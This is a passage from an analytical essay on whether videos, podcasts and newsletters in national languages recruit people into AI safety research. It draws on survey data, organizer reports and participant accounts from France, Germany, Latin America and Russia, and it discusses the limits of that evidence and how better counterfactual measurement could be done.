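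The calculation also shows why view counts are a poor way to rank videos. IA Mania's viewers presumably came for videos about AI, and may have included more programmers and computer science students than Ego's. If one in 5,000 of IA Mania's 25,000 views led to an application, its video would have produced five applicants. Ego's would have produced four if the rate were one in a million. These rates are invented, but no published figure rules them out.

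### Who could have counted

CeSIA, EffiSciences, ML4Good and Pause IA (the French branch of the campaign group PauseAI) do not appear to have published counts of members, course sign-ups or applicants who named a video or podcast as what led them there. A French researcher may well have credited Ego's video in an interview. One such account would show that people can enter the field this way, but not how many do.

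The groups mostly measured things other than recruitment. In its proposal, CeSIA planned to record how many collaborations it set up, study the comments under the videos and track mentions in other media. It also wanted to compare different types of YouTuber, message and format. It did not plan to record sign-ups for courses or bootcamps. This makes sense for a project about public opinion, but even a careful report on those results would not show whether the videos brought people into safety research.

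EffiSciences sorted people by which of its own activities had engaged them. Someone who listened to a French podcast, came to a talk out of curiosity and then joined a bootcamp would count as a success for EffiSciences' events, and the podcast would not be recorded.

ML4Good is the best placed to find out, because its application form already asks for both country and source. The spring 2026 form offered eight sources plus "other", and the summer form offered four more. The added options may give more detail, but they make the two rounds harder to compare, since someone who ticked a broad category in spring might have chosen a narrower one in summer. Also, a viewer who spent a year at CeSIA's meetings before applying would probably name CeSIA rather than the video.

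Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, is the most visible example of media exposure combined with growth. It campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Its former director, Maxime Fournes, has appeared on French television and many podcasts, and many of the podcast episodes passed 100,000 views, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. By mid-2026 Pause IA had more than a hundred paying members and had started ten local groups since December, da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

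The podcasts may have helped, but the branch was also paying staff, holding demonstrations in several cities and getting national press coverage for a campaign around the municipal elections. One popular episode had about a thousand views for every paying member, which is the same problem as with Ego's video on a smaller scale. PauseAI had no reliable figures on participation in its campaigns until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians, and it was still setting up a database of its contacts in 2026. Its members are campaigners, and few are likely to want a research job.

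Da Rui and Fournes don't expect broadcasting to be enough by itself, even though Fournes has done so much of it. They cite Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), who found that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. They also cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and earlier organizing experience.

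Moving to a career in AI safety is much less dangerous than going to Mississippi in 1964, but it is also a big commitment, and EffiSciences had reached a similar conclusion about one-to-one contact. Videos could still help. McAdam studied people who had already applied, so his results can't show how they first heard of the campaign. A video might provide the first contact and a friend the push to act on it. The video may also start the conversation, as it did when Dumas's relatives came to him with questions. A local group could fill the same role for a student with no such relative, provided the student knew the group existed.

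## Evidence from other language communities

View and subscriber figures from other countries have the same weakness as Ego's four million views. A community therefore counts as evidence here only if someone has recorded people taking a next step, such as applying for a course or attending an event.

Organizers in Germany, Latin America and Russia have published records of this kind in English. Organizers in Hungary, Poland, Turkey, Japan, Korea, China and India may have published theirs in their own languages, so the lack of figures from these countries below is not evidence that recruitment fails there.

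Most of the numbers come from five organizers. AIS Collab Germany ran an introductory course with weekly discussion groups. Safe AI Germany is a newer national organization that helps students into research and professionals into new careers. *Carreras con Impacto* (SMalagon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2024) reports on a program of the same name that teaches Latin American students about global catastrophic risks, including AI. AI Safety Colombia and AI Safety México each hosted part of a hackathon in June 2026, in which teams in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region had 48 hours to write a short research report. AI Safety Colombia describes its part in *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*.

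| What people could join | How the organizer found them | Applied or registered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German introductory course, winter 2023 | not stated | 118 | 63 |
| German introductory course, summer 2024 | not stated | 83 | 60 |
| Online courses for Latin American students, up to August 2024 | not stated | 1,449 | 351 accepted |
| Hackathon in Bogotá, June 2026 | WhatsApp groups, professors, LinkedIn | 179 | 33 |
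| Hackathon in Mexico, June 2026 | mainly two partner universities | 106 | 65 |
| German career program for professionals, early 2026 | not stated | 43 | not stated |

None of the organizers reports how many people came because of a video, podcast or newsletter. The WhatsApp groups in Bogotá come closest to national-language media, but they were for people in technology and AI generally.

### Who answered the German survey

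AIS Collab Germany reports that about half of the participants in the winter 2023 course would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety content or programs, and that about a quarter planned a related career. This looks like good evidence that the course itself brought people into the field, because the participants themselves estimated what would have happened without it.

But only about 18 of the 63 participants answered the survey, so "half" means about nine people. In summer 2024, about 8 of 60 answered, and the share who would not otherwise have engaged fell to a quarter, or two people. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson) are 29% to 71% for 9 out of 18 and 7% to 59% for 2 out of 8, so the fall may be due to chance.

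The missing answers are a bigger problem than the small numbers. AIS Collab Germany surveyed people at the end of the course, and by then weekly attendance in winter had dropped from about 90% to about 40%. The people who answered had probably got something out of the course. The true share of winter participants who would not otherwise have found AI safety could be anywhere from 14% (9 of 63), if everyone who didn't reply would have found it anyway, to 86%, if none of them would have. AIS Collab Germany acknowledges the low response and calls its results indicative.

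The question also has a low bar, since reading one article counts as engaging with AI safety content. Participants also had to guess what they would have come across later, at a time when AI was constantly in the news. Six or seven people over both rounds had these career plans, and they may or may not have acted on them. Participants handed in at most six projects. AIS Collab Germany recommends another survey three months after the course, which would be a much better test.

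The role of German is also unclear. The organizers don't state which language the groups used, and they recommend BlueDot's readings, which are in English. By spring 2025 the course had become international, with 32 participants in London, 15 in Paris and only 12 in Berlin. It drew 372 applications that spring with minimal outreach, mostly through established local groups. AI Safety Collab, the wider European program, gives each group an application template and asks it to publicize the course in its own city. Local groups can evidently fill a course this way. Some of their members may have found them through a German podcast, but nobody recorded whether they did.

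Safe AI Germany makes a better argument for using German, but it doesn't have better data. Its director, Jessica Pu Wang, accepts that technical research often happens in English but thinks outreach works best in German, and she has a team of 12 volunteer translators. The German word for "safety", *Sicherheit*, usually makes people think of industrial standards or data privacy, and Safe AI Germany worries that engineers will mistake AI safety for boring compliance work. It plans to describe the problems in terms engineers already respect, such as reliability and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification).

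An engineer with perfect English could make the same mistake. A German presenter who knows about the association can clear it up quickly, so a German video might interest someone who had scrolled past several English ones. The video would then have a counterfactual effect even without a language barrier, but this is a hypothesis. Around the time of its launch event in March 2026, Safe AI Germany had 194 registrations for the event and 43 applications from professionals, but it doesn't report how any of these people heard of the organization.

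### From a student program to a Colombian bootcamp

The best-documented route into a bootcamp is through Carreras con Impacto in Colombia. It accepted 351 students onto its online courses, and about two thirds finished. It then received 62 project proposals and mentored ten of the projects for 14 weeks. Three of the ten were about AI, and most of the final presentations were in Spanish.

Fernando Avalos, who wrote one of the three AI projects, reproduced a piece of interpretability research. ML4Good accepted him, and he founded AI Safety Colombia with José Gelvez, who had written another of the projects. AI Safety Colombia then partnered with ML4Good on a ten-day camp in April 2025, open to people in Latin America with some coding experience. A year later it hosted the Bogotá hackathon.

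Only one bootcamp place is documented from the 1,449 applications, though SMalagon and colleagues wrote soon after the first round of mentoring, and more may have followed. The count also leaves out the most valuable result, which is that Avalos and Gelvez went on to create places for other people. A Spanish video that brought in one future organizer could matter more than one that brought in ten ordinary applicants, but there is no sign that a video played a part in Avalos's or Gelvez's case.

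Malagon and colleagues also report that 63.6% of the mentees would not otherwise have learned about global catastrophic risks or about cause prioritization, which means comparing the world's problems to decide which to work on. That percentage fits 7 out of 11 answers, a sample so small that the true share could be between about 35% and 85%. Most of the mentees weren't working on AI. If those working on AI answered like the rest, the program introduced these ideas to about two people who then chose AI.

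The Bogotá hackathon shows more clearly where applicants came from. Its organizer used an AI agent to find WhatsApp groups, sent personalized emails to about 50 professors and posted on LinkedIn. This brought more than 3,000 people to the website, of whom 179 applied, about one for every 17 visitors. He also spent $180 on LinkedIn adverts, which appeared 10,000 times and produced one application. Website visits and advert appearances aren't strictly comparable, because a visitor has already clicked a link, but he concluded that other organizers should skip paid adverts and write to communities and professors directly.

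He thinks a strong list of judges and speakers, almost all of them Colombian or based in Colombia, did the most to attract good applicants. A Colombian engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk. National-language media could have a similar effect by interviewing researchers from the audience's country, because listeners would learn that someone with a similar background has already entered the field.

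In a survey afterwards, 14 of the 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety. That is at least 42% of the 33 people who came, but the organizer advises taking the figure "with a pinch of salt". People who have just stayed up most of the night finishing a project with new friends are likely to feel committed to the subject. The organizer had also given priority to applicants who had already engaged with AI safety, so many attendees had first encountered it somewhere else, and nobody asked them where.

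The Mexican hackathon reached people at an earlier stage. Most of the 65 participants were students or recent graduates from two universities. Only a handful had encountered AI safety even informally, and none had done research in it. One of their 19 projects won a place in a fellowship run by Apart, which organized the hackathon. These students probably first encountered AI safety through their university or the talks that AI Safety México held beforehand.

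Brazil provides less evidence, although ML4Good has run a camp there. The Brazilian university FGV reports that two former participants in Condor Camp, a residential program for talented students, returned as a mentor and a facilitator. Their return suggests that the camp kept some people involved, but it doesn't show how they discovered the camp.

### What the founders say is missing

Founders of Spanish and Portuguese media think there is too little material on AI risk in those languages. Osmani (2026), who started the newsletter *AI Safety en Castellano*, found very little rigorous work on AI safety in Spanish and no official translations of many of the basic texts. Osmani was new to the effective altruism community and promised weekly posts for three months, beginning with basic concepts. A daily digest of AI risk news in Portuguese and Spanish uses language models to select, summarize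 and translate stories. Its founder had found nothing similar for those readers.

The digest's founder started it just after finishing an ML4Good bootcamp. Something similar happened at Carreras con Impacto, where one of the ten mentored projects was a podcast about global catastrophic risks. The podcast's only recorded outcome is that its host decided to study international law. So far, there is better evidence that Latin American programs lead people to make media than that the region's media bring in participants.

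The Bogotá organizer disagrees with the media founders about what is scarce. He had 179 applicants for about 40 places, so he doesn't think Colombia lacks talented people. He has a full-time job and can only look after the community on nights and weekends. He thinks the community lacks somebody whose job is to keep people working between events.

Both could be right. The applicants in Bogotá may have learned about AI safety in English, and better Spanish material might have produced stronger applicants. But the hackathon accepted only about 60 people, so a popular Spanish podcast would mostly have led to more rejections. For a group with more applicants than places, paying an organizer would probably lead to more entrants than funding another newsletter.

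### Interest without a local field

A student who watches a Portuguese video about AI risk and wants to work on the problem may live somewhere with no group, no supervisor who knows the subject and no employer who would pay for the work. The video can point to courses abroad, but the student would have to study alone, win a competitive place and probably emigrate. Someone who helps to pay the family's bills can't easily spend a year on a plan that is unlikely to succeed. A professor who has never heard of the field may also advise against it.

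Local programs would help, but they tend not to last. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that the two best-known in the region, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at the Mexican university ITAM, have both wound down. It found no university laboratory in Latin America devoted to technical AI safety, and it argues that the region lacks permanent institutions, senior researchers and funding that doesn't depend on one or two foreign donors. A video that recommends Condor Camp will stay online long after the program has ended, and a viewer who needs two years to prepare may find no program to apply to.

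The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub provides much of the support that is missing elsewhere. It has a couple of hundred members, runs in-person courses with BlueDot, and holds weekly workshops where people reproduce recent research in code. It also offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published research without a permanent laboratory, mostly through hackathons and academic workshops. Someone in Buenos Aires who watches a Spanish-language video about AI risk therefore has a local group to go to, while a viewer in a city without one may have no local way to get involved.

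Even so, most of the region's training prepares people to leave. If the aim is to bring people into research, a Colombian who gets a job in London counts as much as any other entrant. But emigration makes the next recruit harder to find, because the person best able to teach beginners has gone. There are other reasons to discount such cases. The strongest students might have found an international program by themselves, and some of those who move abroad may take jobs making AI more capable instead of safer.

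Russia is an extreme example of outreach without follow-up. Samin (2025) writes in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that he and others had contact details for 1,500 winners of Russian and international science competitions, including more than 60 medalists from the international mathematics and informatics olympiads. All had received a Russian edition of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some had also received books about existential risk.

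The audience was very promising, but nobody had time to follow up beyond emailing some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, and "a couple of them became fellows". That is a better result than has been shown for most videos, but the offer of a place came through the email. At least one admirer of the novel claims, without giving a count, that almost everyone of Russian origin in AI safety came in through it. A long novel is also very different from a video, and readers of this one learn a way of thinking more than they learn about the risks of AI.

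The Moscow group Monoid AI Safety Hub offers the kind of next step that Samin's readers lacked. Its seventh AI safety course, held in Russian from March to June 2026, covered evaluations and gave participants five weeks on a project with a mentor. Before applications closed, Monoid expected 100–150 people to take part in Moscow and online. It announced the course in English on LessWrong and asked readers to forward the announcement to Russian speakers. Someone who joined that way would probably say that a friend had told them. Recruiting for a Russian course through an English site also makes it harder to separate English sources from national-language ones.

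### What a chat group adds

The chat group linked under the Czech video gave Jana, the physics student in Prague, several ways to go further.

Most simply, group members pass on announcements. They can share a bootcamp deadline that was set months after a video came out. After the Bogotá hackathon, the organizer began posting entry-level openings every day in the community's WhatsApp group. The Russian-speaking EA community has a Telegram channel and chat for people in several countries, and a Russian translation of 80,000 Hours' career guide. In a chat, a nervous reader can also ask whether a program would take someone like them, which is hard to do with a job board.

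Members can also find people to study or work with. The organizer in Bogotá learned this after he failed to publish a list of participants before the event. One of the best participants dropped out, partly because he couldn't tell who would make a good teammate. Setting up a chat group a month earlier, with a short introduction from each person, would have taken almost no effort. In a separate survey, eight of the nine respondents planned to keep working with someone they had met.

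Somebody who has read Jana's code or argued with her for six months can recommend her to a program. Recommendations may be a group's most valuable benefit, since about half of BlueDot's applicants in March 2024 came through one, but the group needs members whom programs know and trust. According to the Bogotá organizer, Colombia's best technical researchers mostly live abroad, but several mentors joined his hackathon online from Europe. An online group, unlike a weekly café meeting, can keep emigrants like these in touch with beginners at home.

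Chat groups can fail because nobody plans sessions or answers questions, so study partners drift away, as they did from EffiSciences' self-study groups. They can also fail because every member is a beginner. Beginners can share announcements, but they can't judge one another's work or introduce anyone to an employer. Jonathan Mannhart, who organizes a local group in Germany, wrote in support of Safe AI Germany that reading groups often don't introduce members to people who could help them change careers. Kazuki Kimura of AI Safety Tokyo wrote on the same page that his group had existed for a few years but had struggled to expand its activities.

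None of these groups has published how many of its chat members applied to a program. Membership figures would be a poor substitute, because most people in a large chat never post, and some join after they have already applied.

### Entering in mid-career

Chat groups help least when people already have careers. Most steps in the usual route into the field suit a student who can travel for ten days in April, work unpaid over the summer and move to London in the autumn. A 40-year-old editor in Kazan or engineer in Stuttgart may be unable to do this because of children, a mortgage and a regular job. The important conferences are often in Britain or the United States, and people who watch the talks by livestream miss the conversations where attendees hear about jobs.

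Removing one of these obstacles doesn't help people who are still stopped by the others. Among 100 mid-career viewers, some might have no time for full-time study, some no contacts in the field, and some no feel for how its members write and argue in English. If each obstacle independently stops half of the viewers, 12 or 13 get through, and removing one obstacle raises that to 25. But if the same 50 people face all three, a program that removes only one helps none of them get through. Mid-career people outside the main centers are probably closer to the second case, because age, distance and family commitments tend to bring all three obstacles at once.

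A good piece of public work, such as a small set of tests for an AI model with an honest account of the tests' limits, can partly make up for an unfamiliar degree. Contacts are harder to get alone. A chat group can provide a few, but it can't replace a salary, so part-time and paid projects would have to do that. AIS Collab Germany asked for only two or three hours a week and welcomed professionals as well as students. Safe AI Germany's career program received 43 applications, which suggests that at least some people want to move into the field.

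Speakers of the same language can help applicants most with writing. Readers on AI safety forums expect authors to state how confident they are and to make their assumptions explicit. Someone trained to show authority by drawing everything together into a firm conclusion may look careless there, even if their reasoning is just as good. Jones's plan to use writing quality to decide borderline applications would hurt such applicants. A colleague from the same background who has already faced this problem can read a draft application and explain, in Russian or German, which sentences an English-speaking reader will misread.

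## National-language media compared with LessWrong and other English sources

Surveys favor LessWrong and 80,000 Hours over any Czech podcast because they list those two by name and count the podcast only under "podcast" or "other". The best figures come from the EA Survey, which covers AI safety only indirectly. However, it has many respondents, and its questions cover their first contact and what helped them get involved, which is roughly the preparation stage. For the last step there are only personal accounts.

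### Where people first heard of effective altruism

In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from the careers website 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Personal contacts had a bigger lead over 80,000 Hours in *EA Survey 2022*, at 22.6% to 13.5%. LessWrong was the most common answer in 2014, at 39.1%, but by 2024 only 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women named it. About a quarter of the newest members named 80,000 Hours, so a newcomer is now much more likely to have started there than on LessWrong.

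Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women said they started with a video other than a TED talk. More people, 136, named a podcast, but about half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, and another 21% named one of three other American podcasts. About 18 didn't say which podcast, and about 20 named something else. Even if all 38 had listened in a language other than English, they would be 28% of the podcast group, and the real figure is probably far lower because so many other podcasts are in English.

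When the survey asked what had been important for getting involved, 59.2% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours, 45% chose personal contacts and around 20% chose LessWrong. The English outlets' figures are much higher here than for first contact, mostly because respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, and gave 3.73 on average, while the first-contact question allowed only one. Dividing by 3.73 gives 80,000 Hours about 16% of all answers, the same as its share of first contacts, and LessWrong about 5%. Since people typically credit three or four sources, a national-language podcast could easily be one of them without replacing any of the English ones.

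The answers also differed by level of engagement. Highly engaged people were more likely than less engaged people to choose personal contacts (60.9% compared with 26.5%) and a group (40.5% compared with 19%). The gap for podcasts was much smaller (22.8% compared with 16.5%). Some of this difference must arise because people meet more effective altruists as they get more involved. But the pattern fits what EffiSciences concluded in France about one-to-one contact.

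### Why this is only a proxy for AI safety

The survey records how people first heard of effective altruism, which may not be how they became interested in AI safety. People can join the movement for other causes, such as fighting malaria, or work on AI safety without ever joining. Even people who do both may have discovered them years apart. The survey's researchers have found that about 60% of members who prioritize long-term risks such as AI previously prioritized something else. For example, if someone heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2019 but first took AI risk seriously after watching a French video in 2024, the survey would record the friend as the source.

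The survey also probably understates LessWrong's role in AI safety. In an earlier round, 26% of the people who put AI and other long-term causes first had come from LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. If that ratio still held, LessWrong's share in that group would now be above 10%, still below 80,000 Hours' share of the whole sample. 80,000 Hours has since shifted its focus to advanced AI, so its role in AI safety may have grown too.

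The results also depend on which outlets refer people to the survey. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding Astral Codex Ten's referrals lowers its share from 8.4% to 4.6%. A Portuguese newsletter would get a similar boost only if it sent its readers the survey, and readers who never see the survey aren't counted.

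### The missing breakdown by country

A breakdown of first contact by country would help a little, but the survey's published reports don't give one. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, reports where respondents live, how old they are and whether they belong to a local group. About 57% live in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Elsey and Moss suggest that English-speaking countries may have older members partly because most writing on effective altruism has been in English, so people there found it sooner. They have also written separate reports for some national communities, which may contain the missing figures.

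An organizer in Estonia asked for something like this. The organizer estimated that more than 80% of Estonian members had found effective altruism through the group's courses or become involved because of them. One of the survey's researchers compared the 37 Estonian respondents with everyone else and found no very clear differences, but a fairly large difference could go unnoticed in a sample that small.

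Migration would make figures on first contact harder to interpret for some countries. In Switzerland, 62% of respondents had come from another country, as had 34% in Britain. Almost all respondents in Poland were originally from there, so the Polish figures would be among the most informative if enough people answered.

In the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 22.5% of American respondents were LessWrong members, compared with 16.7% of respondents elsewhere. But German respondents were slightly more likely than Americans to choose AI risk as their top cause (21.6% compared with 20.3%), and about 60% of the Germans belonged to a local group. This suggests that people can become interested in AI risk without being LessWrong regulars. It doesn't show that they did so in German, because they could have read other English sources such as 80,000 Hours, or read LessWrong without opening an account.

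### What participants name in their own accounts

People who attend ML4Good often write about it to help future applicants. *Reflections on ML4Good* and *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* describe the camp in Germany. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes a camp its author believes was the first in Asia, with participants from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan, China, Japan and elsewhere. Five more participants wrote LessWrong posts or comments about camps in Britain and France.

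Three other people took different routes. Philippon (2025), in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, explains how she came to organize AI policy events after finishing her studies in France. In *Irem's quick takes*, Irem asks for advice on finding a first job in the field. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a long account of someone's mostly unsuccessful attempt to decide whether AI risk was real.

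| Account | First contact | Preparation | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian project manager, Lyon camp | not named | 80,000 Hours' book (English); other books, articles and podcasts (language not given) | 80,000 Hours job board (English) |
| Londoner with a mathematics background, UK camp, March 2024 | not named | 80,000 Hours career template and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (English) | not named |
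| AI student, UK camp, March 2024 | not named | two BlueDot reading lists (English) | not named |
| Software engineer, UK camp, September 2024 | not named | BlueDot course (English) | not named |
| Participant, French camp, 2025 | not named | not named | a LessWrong post (English) settled the decision to apply |
| *Reflections on ML4Good* | not named | not named | not named |
| *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* | not named | not named | not named |
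| *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* | not named | three chapters of a CeSIA textbook, required by the camp (presumably English) | not named |
| Philippon | not named | volunteering at CeSIA, conferences, "a lot of AI safety content" (language not given) | CeSIA's director recommended her |
| Irem | not named | BlueDot course (English); volunteering at AI Safety Türkiye (language not given) | still looking for a job |
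| *How I failed to form views on AI safety* | local effective altruism group (language not given) | not coded | none |

None of the eleven people in the table names a video, podcast or newsletter in a language other than English. But ten of them don't say where they first heard of AI risk, and the other names a group. The accounts are no use for comparing how people first heard of it, because the writers wanted to tell people what a bootcamp is like.

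The evidence on preparation is a bit more useful. Five people name a course, a reading list or a book from BlueDot or 80,000 Hours, and nobody names an equivalent in another language. There is hardly any evidence on the last step, deciding to apply. The participant in France had already heard of the camp from another source but was unsure about applying until the LessWrong post persuaded them.

The accounts are also heavily biased toward people who use LessWrong, because most of them appeared there. Someone who learned everything from a Turkish chat group would be more likely to tell the story in that group, in Turkish. The accounts aren't independent either, since the participant in France was replying to the Londoner's post and the software engineer linked to earlier reports. At least two of the writers probably didn't need national-language media. One lives in London, and another judges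 the lectures by what a student taking GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16, could follow.

Philippon presents a different difficulty because she fits both the "local" and "LessWrong" categories. She spent two years in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities, which suggests that she came to the field through local, French-speaking organizing. But she also posts regularly on LessWrong and announces Paris meetups for its readers.

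Interviews in other languages might correct some of the bias, though they can have the same problem. In *Building AI Safely*, Vardanian published a machine translation of an interview about AI safety that he gave in 2018, three years after leaving physics to work on AI infrastructure. A representative of the Russian effective altruism society interviewed him, and the recording later appeared on VKontakte, a Russian social network. National-language media like this might first introduce a student in Kazan to AI safety. But the interview took place at a LessWrong meetup on a university campus in St. Petersburg, so the English forum had helped bring together the people who made the Russian recording.

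### Why English takes over later

Whatever someone watched first, their later sources would probably be in English, partly because programs recruit in English. ML4Good announced even its Colombian camp in English on the EA Forum. In its call for summer 2026, it also asked for people who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, events with a local university group, or extensive reading. A Colombian could meet that requirement entirely in Spanish, but BlueDot is the only course provider ML4Good names.

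The teaching material is mostly English too, even when a national organization does the teaching. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a six-week bootcamp for 12 people that the Finnish Center for Safe AI and Effective Altruism Finland ran. Participants studied remotely for five of those weeks, using material based on ARENA's curriculum. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends that beginners use BlueDot's technical course, the Alignment Forum (a research-focused sister site of LessWrong) and ARENA's exercises, which it describes as the best available. A Finnish podcast could recommend all three, but replacing them would take a lot of work.

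New researchers also publish in English, often on LessWrong. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, a LessWrong post was the most common type of publication. A post is quicker to write than a conference paper and other researchers can comment on it the same day, so it suits someone with a small result and no reputation. Readers who want to keep up with the field therefore have to follow the site. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), the writer describes getting busier with a PhD, losing interest in the LessWrong posts they had been skimming, and then no longer following technical safety work closely.

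Lermen suggests that MATS could select partly on something like LessWrong karma, the score users get from readers' votes, if it were harder to game (*Simon Lermen's Shortform*). He thinks academic results and coding experience don't fully show how seriously applicants take the risks. Such a measure would put someone who had spent two years writing good articles in Portuguese at a disadvantage. Lermen also polled one MATS cohort about a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and a "significant minority" seemed to have pre-ordered it. He takes this as a sign of serious engagement, but most of the fellows hadn't ordered the book, so MATS evidently admits plenty of people who are not devoted followers of Yudkowsky.

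### How much a referee in the field matters

Contacts in AI safety may matter even more than publications, because applicants need referees. MATS let applicants for summer 2026 name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort the referees by where they worked and checked which applicants the mentors had ranked. Mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

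Some of that gap comes from the 412 applicants with no categorized referee, only three of whom were ranked. MATS notes that people who leave the process early often never submit references. Excluding this group, the ranking rates are 19.6% for applicants with a safety referee and 8.9% (137 of 1,541) for those without one. This correlation doesn't show that the referee made the difference, because safety researchers are more likely to agree to recommend strong candidates, who would do well with other referees too. Among those who applied to mentors in the empirical track, having a safety referee predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (0.568, where 0.5 is chance).

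Nor do applicants need one. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee from a safety organization.

Such referees aren't an advantage of English media, because nobody gets a reference by reading LessWrong and a national group can provide the necessary contacts at least as well. Philippon saw the job she later took advertised in a Slack channel, but ignored it because it was an internship and asked for event-planning experience. CeSIA's director, who knew her from her volunteer work, then wrote to her personally. Her employer told her that the director's recommendation was the main reason he accepted her. He also needed someone quickly who spoke French and knew about AI safety, and she thinks that may have left him with no other candidates. French therefore helped her at the last step, where English usually dominates. However, her job was in policy operations, and a research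 job would be less likely to require French.

### Handed on, or reading English from the start

Two explanations remain for why entrants mostly mention English sources. National-language media may direct people to those sources, as the Czech chat group did when its members sent Jana links to LessWrong. Or entrants may have read English sources from the start, in which case the Czech video mostly reached other people, or future researchers who were already interested.

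The best evidence that people move from national-language sources to English ones concerns groups and courses. Fernando Avalos went from Carreras con Impacto to ML4Good. Irem took BlueDot's course and volunteered for a Turkish organization, though it isn't clear which came first. CeSIA advises French YouTubers and wrote the textbook for the camp in Singapore, so it is well placed to lead people from a French video to technical reading. There is little evidence about videos and podcasts beyond Dumas's remark about the students at his talk who had seen Ego's video.

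The argument that people use English sources from the start relies on the podcasts in the EA Survey and the five accounts that mention BlueDot or 80,000 Hours. Neither is strong evidence, because most survey respondents live in English-speaking countries and the accounts come largely from LessWrong users, who are the people most likely to have started in English. Some people may also join English-language forums only after training. The AI student at the March 2024 bootcamp had already read BlueDot's material but seems to have become active on LessWrong only after the bootcamp, and wrote about it partly to get into the habit of taking part in the forum.

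Groups seem to lead people from national-language material to English sources, but this is documented for only a few people. Videos and podcasts plausibly do the same, but this is almost undocumented. Among Europeans who read English easily, starting in English is probably more common, though there are no figures to confirm it.

The order of events would distinguish the two explanations. More data on the last step wouldn't, because Jana would tick "job board" either way. The six questions for application forms already cover the year and language of the first contact, so programs would only need to add the year of the first English source and how the person found it. If Jana writes that she saw a Czech video in March and that someone in the Czech chat group sent her to LessWrong in June, the Czech sources led her to the English one. They didn't if she had already found LessWrong two years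 earlier through a link on a programming site.

A survey of 40 Czech-speaking entrants could be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose 40% of entrants started with Czech media if the handover explanation is right, and 5% if the other one is. That would be 16 people or 2, and the 95% confidence intervals (Wilson), 26% to 55% and 1% to 17%, wouldn't overlap. With only 20 entrants, the intervals would overlap slightly. No single camp could supply 40 Czech-speaking entrants, but several programs could pool their answers, or the first survey could cover a larger language such as Spanish.

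It would also help to ask how well people read English when they first heard about AI risk. Some ML4Good participants may have first heard about it at 15, when they could easily follow a French video but not a long LessWrong post. Language could have been a barrier for them then, even though they read English well by the time they applied.

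## How to test whether a video or podcast brought someone in

Even if Jana's application form recorded that she saw a Czech video before she found LessWrong, it couldn't show whether she would have entered safety research just as soon without the video.

Nobody can see what a viewer would have done without the video, so researchers have to compare groups. Comparing viewers with non-viewers works poorly because people already interested in AI risk look for such videos, and YouTube recommends them to those people.

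Viewers of a video can be more likely than non-viewers to enter AI safety even if the video has no effect, because people already interested in AI are more likely to watch it. Suppose a Czech university has 1,000 science students, 100 of whom were interested in AI before the video came out. Of those 100, 60 watch it, as do 90 of the other 900. One in ten of the interested students enters AI safety whether or not they watch, and none of the others do. Then 6 of the 150 viewers enter the field (4%), compared with 4 of the 850 non-viewers (about 0.5%). Viewers are more than eight times as likely to enter, and 60% of entrants can truthfully say they watched the video.

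A program can also ask entrants what they would have done otherwise. The answers are most useful when they include reasons. One AI Safety Camp alumnus who now works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that the camp was their way into the field and that they knew of no other formal program, then or since, that could have replaced it. Others can check that claim against the programs that existed. A viewer might similarly say there was no other Czech source in 2022 and that they read nothing about AI in English.

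Still, such answers can't be added up across programs. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, a respondent said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. But six AI Safety Camp alumni, including both of Apollo's co-founders, have also worked there. Both programs may have been necessary, in which case each can fairly take credit for the whole organization. In the same way, a video, a chat group and a bootcamp could each be credited with bringing Jana in, and a funder who added up their reports would count her three times.

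### How programs measure their own effects

Training programs have more money and closer contact with participants than most video makers, but they haven't solved this problem either. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None of them had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, such as rejected applicants. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had decided how to measure success before a cohort began.

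BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

MATS was one of the more open programs. Its survey reached 72 alumni, or 46% of those from its first four rounds, and 78% of respondents said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The auditor objected to combining those two answers and noted that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, so they might well have become researchers anyway. But being willing to work unpaid would not have given them a mentor, and 72% of alumni considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

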